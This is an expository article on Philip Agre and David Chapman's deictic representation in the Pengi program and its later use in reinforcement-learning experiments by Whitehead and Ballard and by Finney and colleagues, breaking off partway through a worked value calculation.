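# Philip Agre's deictic representation and its later use in robotics and reinforcement learning

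## What deictic representation is and how Pengi used it

Deictic representation is a way for an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to represent things by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing. For example, the agent has something like "the bee I am attacking", which refers to whichever bee it is attacking at the moment, rather than a symbol for one particular bee. Linguists use "deictic" for words like "I", "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. Philip Agre and David Chapman developed the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s and demonstrated it in Pengi, a program that plays a video game. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) presented the program as an example of complex, seemingly planned activity without an explicit model of the world.

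### Planners and world models

Most artificial intelligence work on action at the time started from planning. A planner takes descriptions of the present situation and a goal, and searches for steps that lead from one to the other. A separate program, the executive, then carries out the steps. To search, the planner needs a world model, a database of facts about every object that matters. For a game with bees and ice cubes, the model would hold names such as BEE-34 and ICE-CUBE-61, along with each object's position and properties. Some perceptual process would have to keep all of it current. Agre called this objective representation, because a name like BEE-34 refers to the same bee no matter who is looking or why.

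General knowledge is awkward in such a scheme. A rule about refilling empty cups needs a variable x, where x is a cup and x is empty, and a pattern matcher searches the database for objects that fit. Agre objected that matching is the easy part, because the facts first have to get into the database in the terms the rule requires. In a toy puzzle the programmer types them in, but an agent in a kitchen has to find them by looking, and it could look in many different ways.

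Plans also go out of date. The engineers of Shakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI, had noticed this by 1972. They said that many of the troubles of carrying out a plan would disappear if the robot made a whole new plan after every step, but they ruled that out because it would take too much computation. Pengi can do something close to this because it needs very little computation to decide again what to do.

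In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman dated his break with planning to 1985, when he and several other researchers independently concluded that activity does not need plans and may not benefit from them. Agre and Chapman took a milder position in their 1987 paper. They granted that people often make and follow plans, but claimed that deciding what to do now comes before any planning ahead.

### Entities, aspects and a cup of tea

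Agre defines a deictic representation as one that picks things out indexically, in relation to the agent's body and identity, and functionally, in relation to its goals and projects. The earlier term for the same scheme, "indexical-functional", comes from these two properties. Spector's *Situated Activity*, a set of course notes on the 1987 paper, contrasts objective entries such as (next-to block-213 bee-23) with the paper's own alternatives, such as the-block-I'm-pushing and the-corridor-I'm-running-along.

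An *entity* is a role that something in the world fills for the agent, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. An *aspect* is a condition of one or more entities that the agent registers, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty. The hyphens make each name a single token, so nothing in the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty and the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach marks them as facts about the same cup. The names are only a convenience for the theorist, and Agre insisted that they are not symbols in the agent's head.

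The agent instead has a causal relationship with the cup. Agre described how he kept his tea on a coaster a little to the left of his terminal, glanced at it as he reached for it there, and put it back in the same place. Those habits keep one particular cup in the role. Sometimes the role takes effort to maintain, as when someone brings another round to a table in a bar and has to remember whose glass was whose. An agent registers the aspect "the cup I am drinking from is empty" only if its senses and habits track whether the cup is empty, so a designer has to build that tracking as well as write down the phrase.

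Deictic representation gives an agent what Agre called passive abstraction. Suppose the agent drinks from CUP-37 on Monday and from CUP-38 on Tuesday. An objective representation treats these as two different situations, so the agent can apply Monday's lesson on Tuesday only if it replaces CUP-37 with a variable and later binds that variable to CUP-38. A deictic representation doesn't distinguish the two cups. On both days it represents the situation as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty, so whatever the agent does about an empty cup on Monday it will also do on Tuesday.

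The drawback is that the agent cannot distinguish objects that fill the same role, even when doing so would help, unless it registers some further aspect that differs between them. Transfer between objects also depends on the choice of roles, and Agre admitted that his theory gives limited guidance on choosing them. It does not settle whether an agent should register the-cup-I-am-drinking-from, a broader role that any container could fill, or a narrower one reserved for china tea cups. He and Chapman chose Pengi's roles by hand.

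Agre also collected cases where people seem to make the kind of error that deictic representation would predict. In one, he put his coffee mug on his newspaper at an outdoor café to keep the paper from blowing away. When he later lifted the mug to take a sip, the newspaper blew away. The mug corresponded to two entities, the cup he was drinking from and the paperweight holding down his papers, and while dealing with the first, he did not think of what he knew about the second. Avoiding the error requires registering one more aspect, that the cup and the paperweight are the same thing.

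His other example is similar. A friend had two separate reasons for visiting the office water cooler, thirst and a dry nose. After the cooler moved, he went to the new place without trouble when he was thirsty, but for a couple of weeks a dry nose still sent him to the old one. These anecdotes do not establish that human memory works by entities and aspects, but they do show a drawback of the scheme. Knowledge transfers easily between objects in the same role but poorly between different roles that the same object fills.

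### How Pengi works

Chapman wrote most of Pengi and chose the game it played, a choice Agre admitted he took a while to accept. The game was Pengo, a commercial arcade game. They used a version reimplemented on a Lisp Machine, a workstation designed for Lisp programs. The player steers a penguin around a board full of ice cubes while bees chase it. A bee that gets close enough stings the penguin to death. The penguin and the bees can all kick cubes, and a kicked cube slides in a straight line and kills any bee or penguin it hits. The bees drift toward the penguin, change direction at random every few seconds, and kick a cube at it if they are in a position to.

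Pengi has a visual system, a central system and very little motor control, with three wires carrying the joystick direction and the kick button. The central system consists of several hundred logic gates. It is combinational logic, so its outputs depend only on its present inputs, and it has no memory cells, stored program or pattern matcher. Deictic representation largely makes this possible. Because an aspect has no variables, a single wire can carry it, on for true and off for false, and a gate that joins a few such wires can represent a piece of knowledge about the game. The same gates work for every bee, since none of them refers to a bee by name.

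Much of the difficulty moves into Pengi's visual system. Agre and Chapman based its general design on the work of Shimon Ullman, a vision researcher who had proposed in 1984 that people answer questions about a scene by chaining a small set of basic visual operations into what he called visual routines. Ullman pictured a routine as something like a computer program, but Pengi has no such program. Its central system calls for operations moment by moment, and "routine" is an observer's name for the resulting pattern.

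Pengi has about twenty of these operators, and most of them work through *markers*. A marker is a pointer that the visual system keeps on one object or place, and a marker on a moving object moves along with it. Pengi has six. Some of the operators that matter most are:

- index-thing!, which moves a marker onto a bee, a penguin or a cube;
- index-moving-thing-near!, which moves a marker onto something in motion within a given distance of another marker;
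- warp-freespace!, which starts at one marker, travels across empty space in a given direction and drops a second marker on the first object in the way;
- aligned?, which tests whether two markers lie on a common horizontal or vertical line;
- freespace-between?, which tests whether anything stands between two marked objects.

Pengi uses markers to connect entities to objects on the screen. By convention, marker 0 stays on the penguin and marker 1 on the current bee, the one that Pengi is attacking or running from. Marker 2 scans the other moving objects. When it reaches a bee that is nearer to the penguin than the current one, the circuit moves marker 1 to that bee, and everything the program does about "the current bee" then applies to the new one. Pengi uses marker 3 to check nearby ice cubes as possible projectiles. A cube qualifies if the space between it and the bee is clear, it is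 not already sliding, and the bee is not both closer to it than the penguin is and heading toward it. The last condition guards against the bee reaching the cube first and kicking it back.

Pengi's lines of reasoning may call for different moves, or for the same operator, at the same time. Agre and Chapman designed circuitry to handle this. One group of gates outputs a proposed action, other groups can output objections, and Pengi takes the action if no objection remains. Where this circuitry became too complicated, they gave Pengi a second copy of the operator.

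The central system's one aid to memory is a set of delay lines, which supply the gates with the results of visual operations from both the current clock cycle and the previous one. Without them, the circuit could not match a result to the question it answered, for instance whether an operator had just been applied to a bee or to a gap between cubes. Pengi's only other memory from one moment to the next is the position of its markers.

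### The two-ice-cube trick

Pengi's best tactic applies when no ice cube is in line with a bee. The penguin could wait for the bee to move into line, but it can also kick one cube so that it slides up against another and stops in line with the bee. The penguin then walks around behind the first cube and kicks it again, this time at the bee.

A planner would find this by simulating the first kick in its world model, whereas Pengi checks it on the screen. One marker tracks the cube that the penguin has just kicked, whose direction is known. An operator moves from that marker in the direction of travel and places a second marker on the first thing it meets. Of the operators Agre lists, warp-freespace! fits this description. The second marker is now on the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with, and further operators can test its other relevant properties. Before the first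 kick, similar operations establish that the channels from the first cube to the second and from the stopping point to the bee are clear.

The two designs differ most at the second kick. A planner's executive kicks again because it has reached step two of its plan, while Pengi's circuit, which has no such steps, detects a stationary cube with a clear line to a bee. This is the condition for an ordinary attack, so the penguin goes behind the cube and kicks it, regardless of how the cube got there. If another bee knocks the stopping cube away or comes too close, Pengi's action changes on the next cycle. Pengi may drop the attack halfway, deal with the new bee, and resume if the cubes are still in position. No part of the program represents the trick as a whole, although Agre and Chapman had foreseen it when they wired the gates.

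### What Pengi left out

People built all of that circuitry by hand, using their own understanding of the game. Agre acknowledged that if the bees changed their behavior substantially, Pengi could not form the new representations it would need.

Pengi's vision is also simulated. Its visual system reads the game's internal data instead of processing an image, and computes what each visual operator would have returned. Pengi can therefore tell a bee from a cube without having to recognize either in an image. Agre defended this on the ground that the arcade game's figures have distinct colors and shapes, which is reasonable for Pengo but would not be for a cluttered kitchen. The whole board is also visible all the time, so the game doesn't test what happens to an entity when the object that fills it goes out of sight.

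Agre rated Pengi "a little better than I am", meaning that it won from time to time and usually put up a good fight. He called himself a beginner, and said that Chapman, an expert, played in ways the two of them could not describe well enough to wire into Pengi. This evidence suggests that the design works for a fast, unpredictable game, but it does not show how Pengi would compare with a planner at the same task. Agre later gave deictic representation and Pengi a chapter each in *Computation and Human Experience*, and Chapman presented a second program, Sonja, in his doctoral thesis, Chapman (1990).

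### Three objections

Many people who encountered Pengi said that its markers and entities were just variables. Agre replied that calling them variables stretches the word until it is useless. He argued that a variable connects two things inside a machine, the variable and its current value, whereas a marker connects an agent to an object outside it. This argument is stronger for a robot with a camera than for Pengi as it actually ran, because Pengi's "outside" objects were records in the same computer's memory. Even so, there is a practical difference. A pattern matcher may have to try its variables against many combinations of objects, whereas Pengi runs no such search because each of its operators works on whichever markers its inputs specify. Spector lists avoiding those combinatorics among the advantages of the approach.

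A more serious objection is that some individuals need names. Pengo's bees are interchangeable, so Pengi loses nothing by ignoring which is which, but identity would matter if one bee were especially dangerous or if the agent dealt with people. Agre replied that expressing an individual's identity is easy, and that keeping track of it is hard with or without a name. It is nearly impossible, for example, to follow one monster in a video game among identical ones. In daily life, people manage by marking things or keeping them in special places. They also often remember where they met an acquaintance and what he does for a living, but not his name. Agre accepted that proper names are sometimes useful, but he treated them as part of natural language, which an agent would use on top of deictic representation. The agent would still need a way to tell apart two objects that look alike when its task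 depends on which is which. Pengi has only its markers, and a marker no longer picks out an object once it moves to another.

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, cognitive scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the third objection. In *Situated Action* (1993), they argued that systems like Pengi are symbolic after all. They counted any pattern as a symbol if it designates something and the system can compare it with other patterns. By that standard, "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" is a symbol because it denotes whatever bee is chasing the agent, much as "the largest disk not on the goal peg" denotes a disk in an ordinary symbolic program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Vera and Simon argued that markers are symbols too. They pointed out that the bee isn't physically marked, so the mark must be inside the agent, and that a lasting relation between agent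 and bee requires some internal state.

Agre responded in the same issue of *Cognitive Science* with *The Symbolic Worldview*. Clancey, in a response also titled *Situated Action*, accused Vera and Simon of making a category error by treating structures in the brain as the same kind of thing as the texts and diagrams that people read and manipulate.

Vera and Simon were right on the narrow point about markers, and Agre himself said that much of Pengi's state comes from them. Their wider conclusion that Pengi is symbolic changes less than it seems to, because they were willing to call even the firing of a neuron a symbol. Pengi could hardly fail to qualify under that definition, but it would still have no names for individual bees and no plan. Vera had also worked with Bonnie John and Allen Newell on a model of an expert *Super Mario Bros. 3* player in Soar, a thoroughly symbolic architecture.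 That model had attributes such as "closest-enemy" that different objects could fill, and Vera and Simon called these indexical-functional representations, the same as Pengi's. If they were right, deictic representation does not require giving up symbols, and its usefulness has to be judged separately from whether a system is symbolic.

They added that the real challenge for both programs was learning, which Pengi did not attempt. Later researchers tried reinforcement learning on agents with markers. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. From many such steps, it adjusts its *policy*, the rule that gives an action for each state, to collect as much reward as it can over time.

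## How Whitehead and Ballard's system learned where to look

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, combined reinforcement learning with deictic representation because each seemed to supply what the other lacked. Pengi decides quickly, but people had to wire in everything it knows. A reinforcement learner also decides quickly, since it only looks up the action for its current state, and it learns its policy by trial and error. But the learning systems of the time were weak in perception. Most assumed that some unspecified sensory system would deliver a complete description of the world. In a world of blocks, the number of possible descriptions grows roughly with the factorial of the number of blocks, and the factorial of 20 is more than two quintillion. Most of the differences between these descriptions are irrelevant to the task.

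A deictic agent with a couple of markers avoids these numbers, but it has to learn which objects to mark as well as what to do with them. Whitehead and Ballard pointed out that this is circular, because the agent must represent the situation properly before it can learn the task, but must know something about how to do the task before it can learn what to represent.

### A robot with two markers

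Their simulated robot picks up and puts down red, green and blue blocks. It has an action marker, which determines where the hand works, and an attention marker, which is only for looking. Its internal state consists of 20 bits:

- four bits about the whole scene, for whether anything red, green or blue is present and whether the hand is holding something;
- seven bits about the object under each marker, giving its color, whether it is a block or the table, how many blocks are on top of it, whether it rests on the table and whether it is in the hand;
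- two bits for whether the markers line up vertically and horizontally.

Twenty bits allow about a million internal states at most, however many blocks there are.

The robot has 14 actions. It can grasp the object at the action marker or place a held block there, and it can move the action marker to something red, green or blue, to the top or bottom of a stack, or to the table. Whitehead and Ballard called these eight actions overt. They included the marker moves because the action marker's position affects what the hand can do next. The other six actions move the attention marker in the same ways. These are perceptual actions, which change only what the robot sees. The learning method depends on this distinction, which Agre and Chapman had not drawn.

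Because the representation is so small, the robot can't make a decision that depends on the features of three separate blocks. Whitehead and Ballard accepted this limit because they thought many interesting problems require keeping track of only a few objects at a time.

### Q-learning and the Markov property

Whitehead and Ballard started with Q-learning, a method from Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis. The agent keeps a table of action values. Each entry Q(x, a) estimates the total discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in state x and acts as well as it can from then on. To discount a reward, the agent multiplies it by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The value of a state, V(x), is the highest action value for that state.

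In the one-step version, the agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one, so that it keeps trying the alternatives. After each action it notes the reward r and the new state x′, and corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [r + γV(x′) − Q(x, a)]

The term r + γV(x′) is a new estimate of the action's value, based on one more step of experience. The bracketed term is therefore the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update. Over many trials, a reward raises the value of the state just before it, then the state before that, and so on.

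This works only if V(x′) can accurately summarize the future reward from x′ onward. That requires the Markov property, which means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of what happened before. Watkins showed that one-step Q-learning will find an optimal policy if this property holds and the agent explores enough and lowers its learning rate appropriately.

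### Two situations that look the same

Markers break the Markov property. If both markers sit on a blue block, the robot may receive the same 20 bits from two quite different piles. A single pile also gives different bits when the attention marker moves from a green block to a blue one. Whitehead and Ballard (1990), in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*, had already named this problem *perceptual aliasing*, in which one internal state represents several world states or one world state produces several internal states.

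They demonstrated the damage on a row of states, s0 to s6, followed by a goal. The agent can move left or right. It receives 5000 on reaching the goal and nothing elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. The true value of a state is 5000 × 0.8^(d − 1), where d is the number of steps to the goal. State s5 is two steps away and worth 4000, while s2 is five steps away and worth 2048. The agent cannot sense any difference between these two states, so it has one internal state, M, for both.

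A worked illustration shows what one-step learning does with M. Suppose that the agent always starts at s0 and correctly moves right, so that it passes through s2 and s5 equally often. The value of M settles at the average of what follows from each:

M = ½ × 0.8 × V(s3) + ½ × 0.8 × V(s6)

V(s6) is 5000, because the next step earns the reward. State s4 leads to s5, which the agent sees as M, so V(s4) is 0.8M, and V(s3), one step further back, is 0.64M. Substituting these gives

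M = 0.256M + 2000, so M = 2000 ÷ 0.744 ≈ 2,688

and V(s4) is 0.8 × 2,688, or about 2,150.

From s3, the agent can step right to s4, which has a value of 2,150, or left to s2, which looks like M and so has a value of 2,688. Stepping back therefore looks better than going on. The estimate for M is high because M is sometimes s5, which is close to the goal, but a step back from s3 always leads to s2.

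Whitehead and Ballard found the same false peak at s2 in the learned values of their own simulation when they held the agent to the correct policy 99% of the time. When they let the policy adapt, it moved away from the optimum. The agent then visited s5 less often, the false peak shrank, and going right became attractive again, which brought the peak back. They concluded that the system would oscillate from policy to policy without settling.

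Crook (2006), in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, later qualified this result by running the same chain with a discount of 0.9 and gradually reducing the random actions to none. One-step Q-learning then settled on the optimal policy in just over 65% of runs. When random actions continued at a rate of 1%, the policies kept oscillating, as Whitehead and Ballard had said. A likely reason is that Q-learning changes an action's value only when the agent takes that action, so an agent that has stopped experimenting at s3 never finds out how good the step back looks.

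Crook also tried SARSA(λ), a method that keeps a fading record of recent states and actions and updates all of them when a reward arrives. It relies less on the value of the next state, so a false peak at M does less harm. SARSA(λ) found the optimal policy in every run.

### The lion algorithm

Whitehead and Ballard's solution was to have the agent look around before it acts and learn which views to trust. They called an internal state *consistent* if a single action is best in every world state it stands for and has the same true value in all of them. M is inconsistent because moving right, though correct in both s2 and s5, is worth 2048 in one and 4000 in the other. Pengi's gates could treat two situations alike whenever the same action was right in both, but a one-step learner also needs the two to be equally far from the reward.

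The method takes its name from the "lion's share" of credit or blame that one view receives for each overt action. A full cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent takes four perceptual actions, moving the attention marker each time, and collects up to five internal states that all represent the same world state.
2. It takes the highest value among these views as the value of the world state.
3. It searches all the views for the overt action with the highest value, and takes that action 90% of the time. Otherwise it picks an overt action at random. The view that gives the chosen action its highest value becomes the lion.
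4. After acting, it looks around again and compares the lion's action value with r + γV for the new world state. If the lion's value was too low, the agent corrects it by the ordinary Q-learning rule. If it was too high, the agent resets it to zero.
5. The other views receive a much smaller correction, in proportion to the lion's error.

The reset suppresses inconsistent states because their estimates are averages, which are too high for some of the situations they cover. Suppose the agent in the chain had a second view that distinguished s2 from s5. The first time the agent relied on M's estimate of 2,688 in s2, the return would be at most 2,048. The agent would then reset M to zero, and the other view would become the lion. In a deterministic world, a consistent state has only one true value. Its estimate can rise to that value without exceeding it, provided the states between it and the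 goal also have consistent lions, so consistency spreads backwards from the goal.

The agent learns where to look from the same values. Each perceptual action has its own action value, which moves toward the value of the view it produces. Since the values of inconsistent views keep dropping to zero, the perceptual actions that lead to consistent views end up with higher values.

Whitehead and Ballard had first tried a gentler method, which subtracts from each value a measure of how much the returns vary. Grefenstette had used it successfully in a missile-evasion task, but it performed poorly on block stacking. This was partly because the agent encounters some of the situations represented by an internal state more often than others, so the returns from a badly inconsistent state can appear to vary very little.

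### Picking up the green block

The test task was to pick up a green block. Each trial used a random pile of four blocks, exactly one of them green, and the robot received a reward of 5000 when it had the green block in its hand. If it had not succeeded after 30 overt actions, it went on to the next pile. In the easiest piles nothing was on top of the green block, and in the hardest the robot had to remove three other blocks first.

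The attention marker belongs on the green block, where the robot can see how many blocks are on top and therefore how far it is from the reward. If the marker is on a blue block, piles that need different amounts of unstacking could produce the same sensory bits.

Whitehead and Ballard ran 1000 trials and averaged the results over 200 runs. The robot took close to the limit of 30 steps per trial at first and just under 12 by the end, which they estimated at about 125% of the optimum. Part of the excess came from the 10% of overt actions that the robot chose at random, and part from trials in which it did not find a consistent view in four glances. The robot improved immediately on the easiest piles, after 10 to 20 trials on piles with one block to remove, after 50 to 60 on piles with two, and after 70 to 80 on piles with three. Whitehead and Ballard did not have to arrange the piles in order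 of difficulty, because the robot gave up on those it could not yet solve.

At the end, the system still failed on about 10% of the hardest piles. When the limit was raised to 40 steps, it almost always had enough time to solve them. Its value estimates were less reliable than its behavior. After 1000 trials, the lion's value was still too high about 45% of the time in the hardest states, compared with about 5% in the easiest. Resetting one value near the goal makes the values of earlier states look too high too, so one reset tends to trigger others.

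In a second experiment, Whitehead and Ballard added up to 20 extra blocks to the scene. The robot had only two bits for stack height and could not distinguish between stacks of four or more blocks, so some world states had no consistent view. Solution times rose slightly and the success rate fell slightly, mostly on the hardest piles.

The task was hard to learn. According to Crook, Whitehead found in 1992 that ordinary Q-learning did only slightly better than random choice on a block task of this kind. But learning where to look was easy, because one of the six perceptual actions moves the attention marker straight to a green object. The designers had already provided this action, and the robot had to learn that it was useful.

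### Where the assumptions fail

The algorithm treats any variation in return as a sign of aliasing, which is safe only if the world is deterministic. If a stack occasionally falls over by chance, the agent will sometimes overestimate the return even from an unaliased view, and will then reset that view's value. Whitehead and Ballard warned that one such accident could destroy an otherwise perfect policy. They suggested tolerating small overestimates, or resetting the value to 95% of the lower estimate instead of to zero, but had tested neither.

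The algorithm also needs at least one consistent view of every world state to be available at the moment of decision. A bus driver who hears the exit bell has to remember it until the next stop, when nothing in sight may show that it rang. An agent in that position would need some memory of past observations, because more glances would not help.

Crook later compared the lion algorithm with SARSA(λ) on ten random grid worlds. The agent saw the eight squares around it and could take a perceptual action to see three more in a chosen direction. Since these worlds had negative rewards, Crook changed the reset from zero to the lowest value seen so far. Across all the settings tried, the lion algorithm learned a policy that reached the goal from every starting point in 39% of trials, compared with 88% for SARSA(λ) with the same agent. At each method's best settings, the lion algorithm did so in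 90% of trials and SARSA(λ) in 100%.

The comparison does not show how SARSA(λ) would have done on the green-block task, because its tasks were not block worlds and nothing guaranteed a consistent view of every square. But it is evidence against a separate cycle for looking, since SARSA(λ) chose both looking and moving actions from a single list and did better.

### The fruitcake problem

Some tasks that a person can program with markers are beyond this kind of learner. The clearest case came out of a dispute about Pengi. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued against universal plans, which give an agent a ready-made action for every situation. An agent with n on-off sensors can face 2ⁿ situations, and he calculated that a circuit assigning arbitrary actions to them would need on the order of 2ⁿ gates. He classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan, reasonable for a video game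 but too inflexible for tasks that call for thought. His example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9!, or 362,880, possible situations. A colleague, Nils Nilsson, managed it only by adding sensors designed for the problem, such as one that detected how much of the word was already in place.

Chapman replied that the calculation applies to arbitrary functions, whereas real tasks have structure that a circuit can exploit. He wrote Blockhead, a Pengi-like program with 152 gates, in one day. It copies any stack it is shown, and he demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which allow about 10⁵⁶ configurations. He said it would need only a small modification to spell a fixed word.

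Blockhead keeps one marker on the block it is copying in the model stack. It reads the letter, puts a second marker on another block with that letter, and puts a third on top of any blocks piled above it. It moves those blocks to the table until the second and third markers are on the same block, then puts that block on the copy and moves the first marker up one place. When the first marker reaches empty space, the copy is complete. Chapman also describes one marker for the table and one for the growing copy, for a total of five, although Whitehead and Ballard wrote that the program had four.

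Whitehead and Ballard acknowledged that their system could not learn this task even with four more markers. Four markers can confirm that four letters are in the right place, but the word has nine, so the agent cannot tell from any view that it has finished. Blockhead does not need such a view because it builds from the bottom up. Everything below its current place is already correct, and the position of the first marker records how far it has got. Blockhead also does not need to know how many steps remain, which depends on junk that might have no marker pointing at it. The lion algorithm does need this information, because a view is consistent only if it always stands for the same distance from the reward. Whitehead and Ballard wrote that a separate marker for every letter would help, but they found that unsatisfactory because Chapman had shown that four were enough.

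## Why deictic representation slowed learning in the 2002 MIT experiments

Whitehead and Ballard had tailored both the robot's actions and its learning rule to the green-block task. A decade later, Finney, Gardiol and colleagues at MIT gave the same task to deictic agents with general-purpose actions and fairly standard learning methods (*The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, 2002). These agents did worse than one that used a full-propositional representation, a list of true-or-false facts covering every named object in the scene.

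The group had expected deictic representation to speed up learning, for three reasons. Passive abstraction would let the agent apply what it learned about one object to others. The number of possible observations would depend only on the number of markers, so extra objects should do little harm. And an agent that attended only to what mattered for its current activity would not have to learn to ignore everything else.

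### The task and the agents

The agent had to pick up a green block that started underneath a red one on a table three blocks wide. A larger setup added a blue block as a distraction.

Both deictic agents had two markers. They used one, the *focus*, for looking and acting, and the other for keeping track of a place. The "focused" agent perceived the color of the block under its focus, whether that block was in its hand, and whether the extra marker was next to it. The "wide" agent perceived similar details about both marked blocks. Each agent had 12 actions, which let it move the focus one step in any of four directions, move it directly to something of a given color, bring the focus to the marker or the marker to the focus, pick up a block, and put one down. Picking up worked only if the focus was on the top block of a stack.

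The full-propositional agent perceived each block's color, its position, and which block was underneath it. The agent picked up blocks by name. Because the group reshuffled the names on every trial, it had to learn the same rule for each assignment of names.

| | Full-propositional | Focused deictic | Wide deictic |
|---|---|---|---|
| World states, without the blue block | 5,760 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
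| World states, with the blue block | 172,800 | 8,640 | 8,640 |
| Possible observations, without the blue block | about 10 billion | 512 | 4,096 |
| Possible observations, with the blue block | about 3 trillion | 512 | 4,096 |

The state counts include the arrangement of the blocks and the assignment of names or the positions of the markers. The propositional agent has far more observations than states because the observation count includes impossible arrangements, such as two blocks that each rest on the other.

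### Two learners with a short memory

The small deictic observations lead to *partial observability*, meaning that what the agent perceives now does not determine the world state. An agent that sees a red block can't tell whether the block is still on top of the green one or already on the table. Whitehead and Ballard's lion algorithm avoided such ambiguous views. The MIT group instead gave its deictic agents a window of recent observations and actions. The window made the number of possible inputs too large for a table of action values, so the group tried two ways of approximating the values.

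The first learner used a small neural network for each action. Each network estimated its action's value from the current observation and a few earlier observations and actions. The group trained these networks with SARSA(λ), which was more stable than Q-learning under partial observability.

The second learner grew a tree and was based on the G algorithm from Chapman and Kaelbling's *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (1991). The G algorithm starts with a single internal state and splits it only where the split helps predict reward. Below each leaf, it keeps a "fringe" of possible distinctions, such as whether the focus is on something green. If a statistical test shows that rewards differ across a distinction, the algorithm adds that distinction to the tree permanently. In one of Chapman and Kaelbling's domains, the G algorithm had reliably found the optimal policy,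 while none of their neural-network runs did.

U-Tree, which McCallum (1996) described in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, extends this idea by letting a branch depend on what the agent saw or did several steps earlier. The tree therefore uses more memory in situations where it helps and less elsewhere. The MIT group tried U-Tree first, but decided that a correct version of its splitting test would be too slow because it would have to recalculate values throughout the tree each time. They settled on a version of G that could also split on past observations and actions.

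### What happened

With neural networks, the full-propositional agent learned best in the smaller setup. When the group added the blue block, the deictic agents did worse than before. The group had expected the gap between the deictic and full-propositional agents to narrow, because the deictic agents' task and observations stayed the same. But the blue block increased the number of world states without giving the deictic agents any new way to tell them apart. For the focused agent, the average number of states per possible observation rose from about 2 to about 17.

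For a master's thesis on the same project, *Exploring Deictic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Finney also ran the smaller setup for longer. The propositional agents appeared to settle on the optimal policy. In every deictic run, the agent found a good policy at some point but did not keep it.

With the tree, the deictic agents learned faster at first than with neural networks, at least in the smaller setup. They stopped improving when the tree reached the size limit that the group had set to avoid running out of memory, and they never did as well as the propositional agent with neural networks. The propositional agent made no progress with the tree in either setup. Its tree needed separate branches for each assignment of names, and Finney calculated that just deciding which block to pick up with an empty hand would take 113 leaves and 6,667 fringe nodes.

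### Losing the place

The group first suspected that exploration was slowing the deictic agents' learning. All the agents took a random action 10% of the time, and a deictic agent's random actions often move its focus. The next pick-up or put-down then applies to a different block or stack, and the agent cannot directly perceive where its focus has moved.

*Learning with Deictic Representation* (Finney, Gardiol and colleagues, 2002), a longer technical report on the experiments, estimates how often random actions help. When the deictic agent's focus is on the clear green block, one action in 12 reaches the goal and about 48% of random choices take the agent further from it. At the start, a random action has about a 13% chance of moving the propositional agent closer to the goal and no chance of moving it further away.

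The researchers then measured how long agents acting entirely at random took to reach the goal, over 10,000 trials for each arrangement. The time rose much faster for the deictic agent as the researchers added blue blocks. Its longer solution does not fully explain this, since a propositional agent with a seven-step task showed a much smaller increase. Removing the two actions that link the focus and the extra marker made little difference.

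A new pick-up action, which took the top block from whichever stack the focus was on, did make a difference. The random deictic agent's time then grew at about the same rate as the propositional agent's. With neural networks and the new actions, the deictic agents learned about as fast as the propositional agent in the smaller setup and slightly faster in the larger one.

This is the best evidence in the study that deictic agents can compete, but the new action also made the task easier. The agent could now look at the green block, pick up whatever was on top of that stack, look at the table if its hand was full, and put the block down there, all without using memory. The group found the fix unsatisfying because it worked by making the focus of attention matter less.

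### Histories that don't help

With the original actions, the agent needed its history, but sometimes the history didn't help. Suppose the agent is looking at the red block. If it was just looking at the green block and moved its focus up, the red block must be on top of the green one, and the agent should pick up the red block. If it has just put the red block down on the table, it should find the green block. But if it was looking at the table and then jumped its focus to something red, it could have done so before or after moving the red block. The last two observations and the action between them would be the same in both cases.

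Finney and colleagues concluded that no amount of history would make the task Markov. This is true of any fixed-length window, because the agent can look back and forth between the table and the red block until everything informative has dropped out of it. But an agent that could store one fact indefinitely, such as "I have moved the red block off the green one", could look at the table as often as it liked and still know what to do.

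Another problem with the tree was that many histories describe the same situation. Looking up from the green block leads to the same place as looking down from it, then up, then up again. The algorithm cannot detect that these histories are equivalent, so it may grow a separate branch for each one and relearn the same thing in every branch.

Changes in the agent's policy also add branches. The group demonstrated this in a seven-cell maze where the agent sensed only the walls around it. In one run, the tree used the agent's previous move to distinguish two dead ends, although their walls would have been enough. The split made sense at first because, under its poor policy, the agent usually entered one dead end by going east and was usually in the other after going south or west. Once the policy improved, the split was useless, but the algorithm could not remove it and had to repeat any useful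 later split on each side. More branches also allowed more complicated policies, which needed more branches to represent their values. When the group held the policy fixed, the tree grew few or no unnecessary splits.

Finney tried growing a fresh tree from the policy learned in the first one, but the smaller tree did not improve learning. More fundamentally, the agent needed an informative history to learn a good policy, but its history became informative only if it already behaved sensibly. Two cells in the maze looked identical but required different moves. An agent that keeps walking into the west wall in both will fill its history with identical observations and learn nothing about which cell it is in.

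### Good policies that did not last

To separate learning from tree growth, Finney hand-built a tree with the distinctions that a good policy needs, so the agent had to learn only the action values. In every run, the agent found the optimal policy and later lost it.

The trouble came from a leaf for looking at the green block with an empty hand, when the agent had not just looked up from it. The block might be covered or clear. The agent could try to pick it up immediately, or it could check by moving the focus up. In Finney's simplified model, success earns 2, a failed action −0.2 and any other action −0.1, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent always checks, the true values are as follows:

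- **Clear:** picking up is worth 2.0, and checking is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.7.
- **Covered:** checking is worth −0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 1.7 ≈ 1.19, and trying to pick up is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 1.19 ≈ 0.87.

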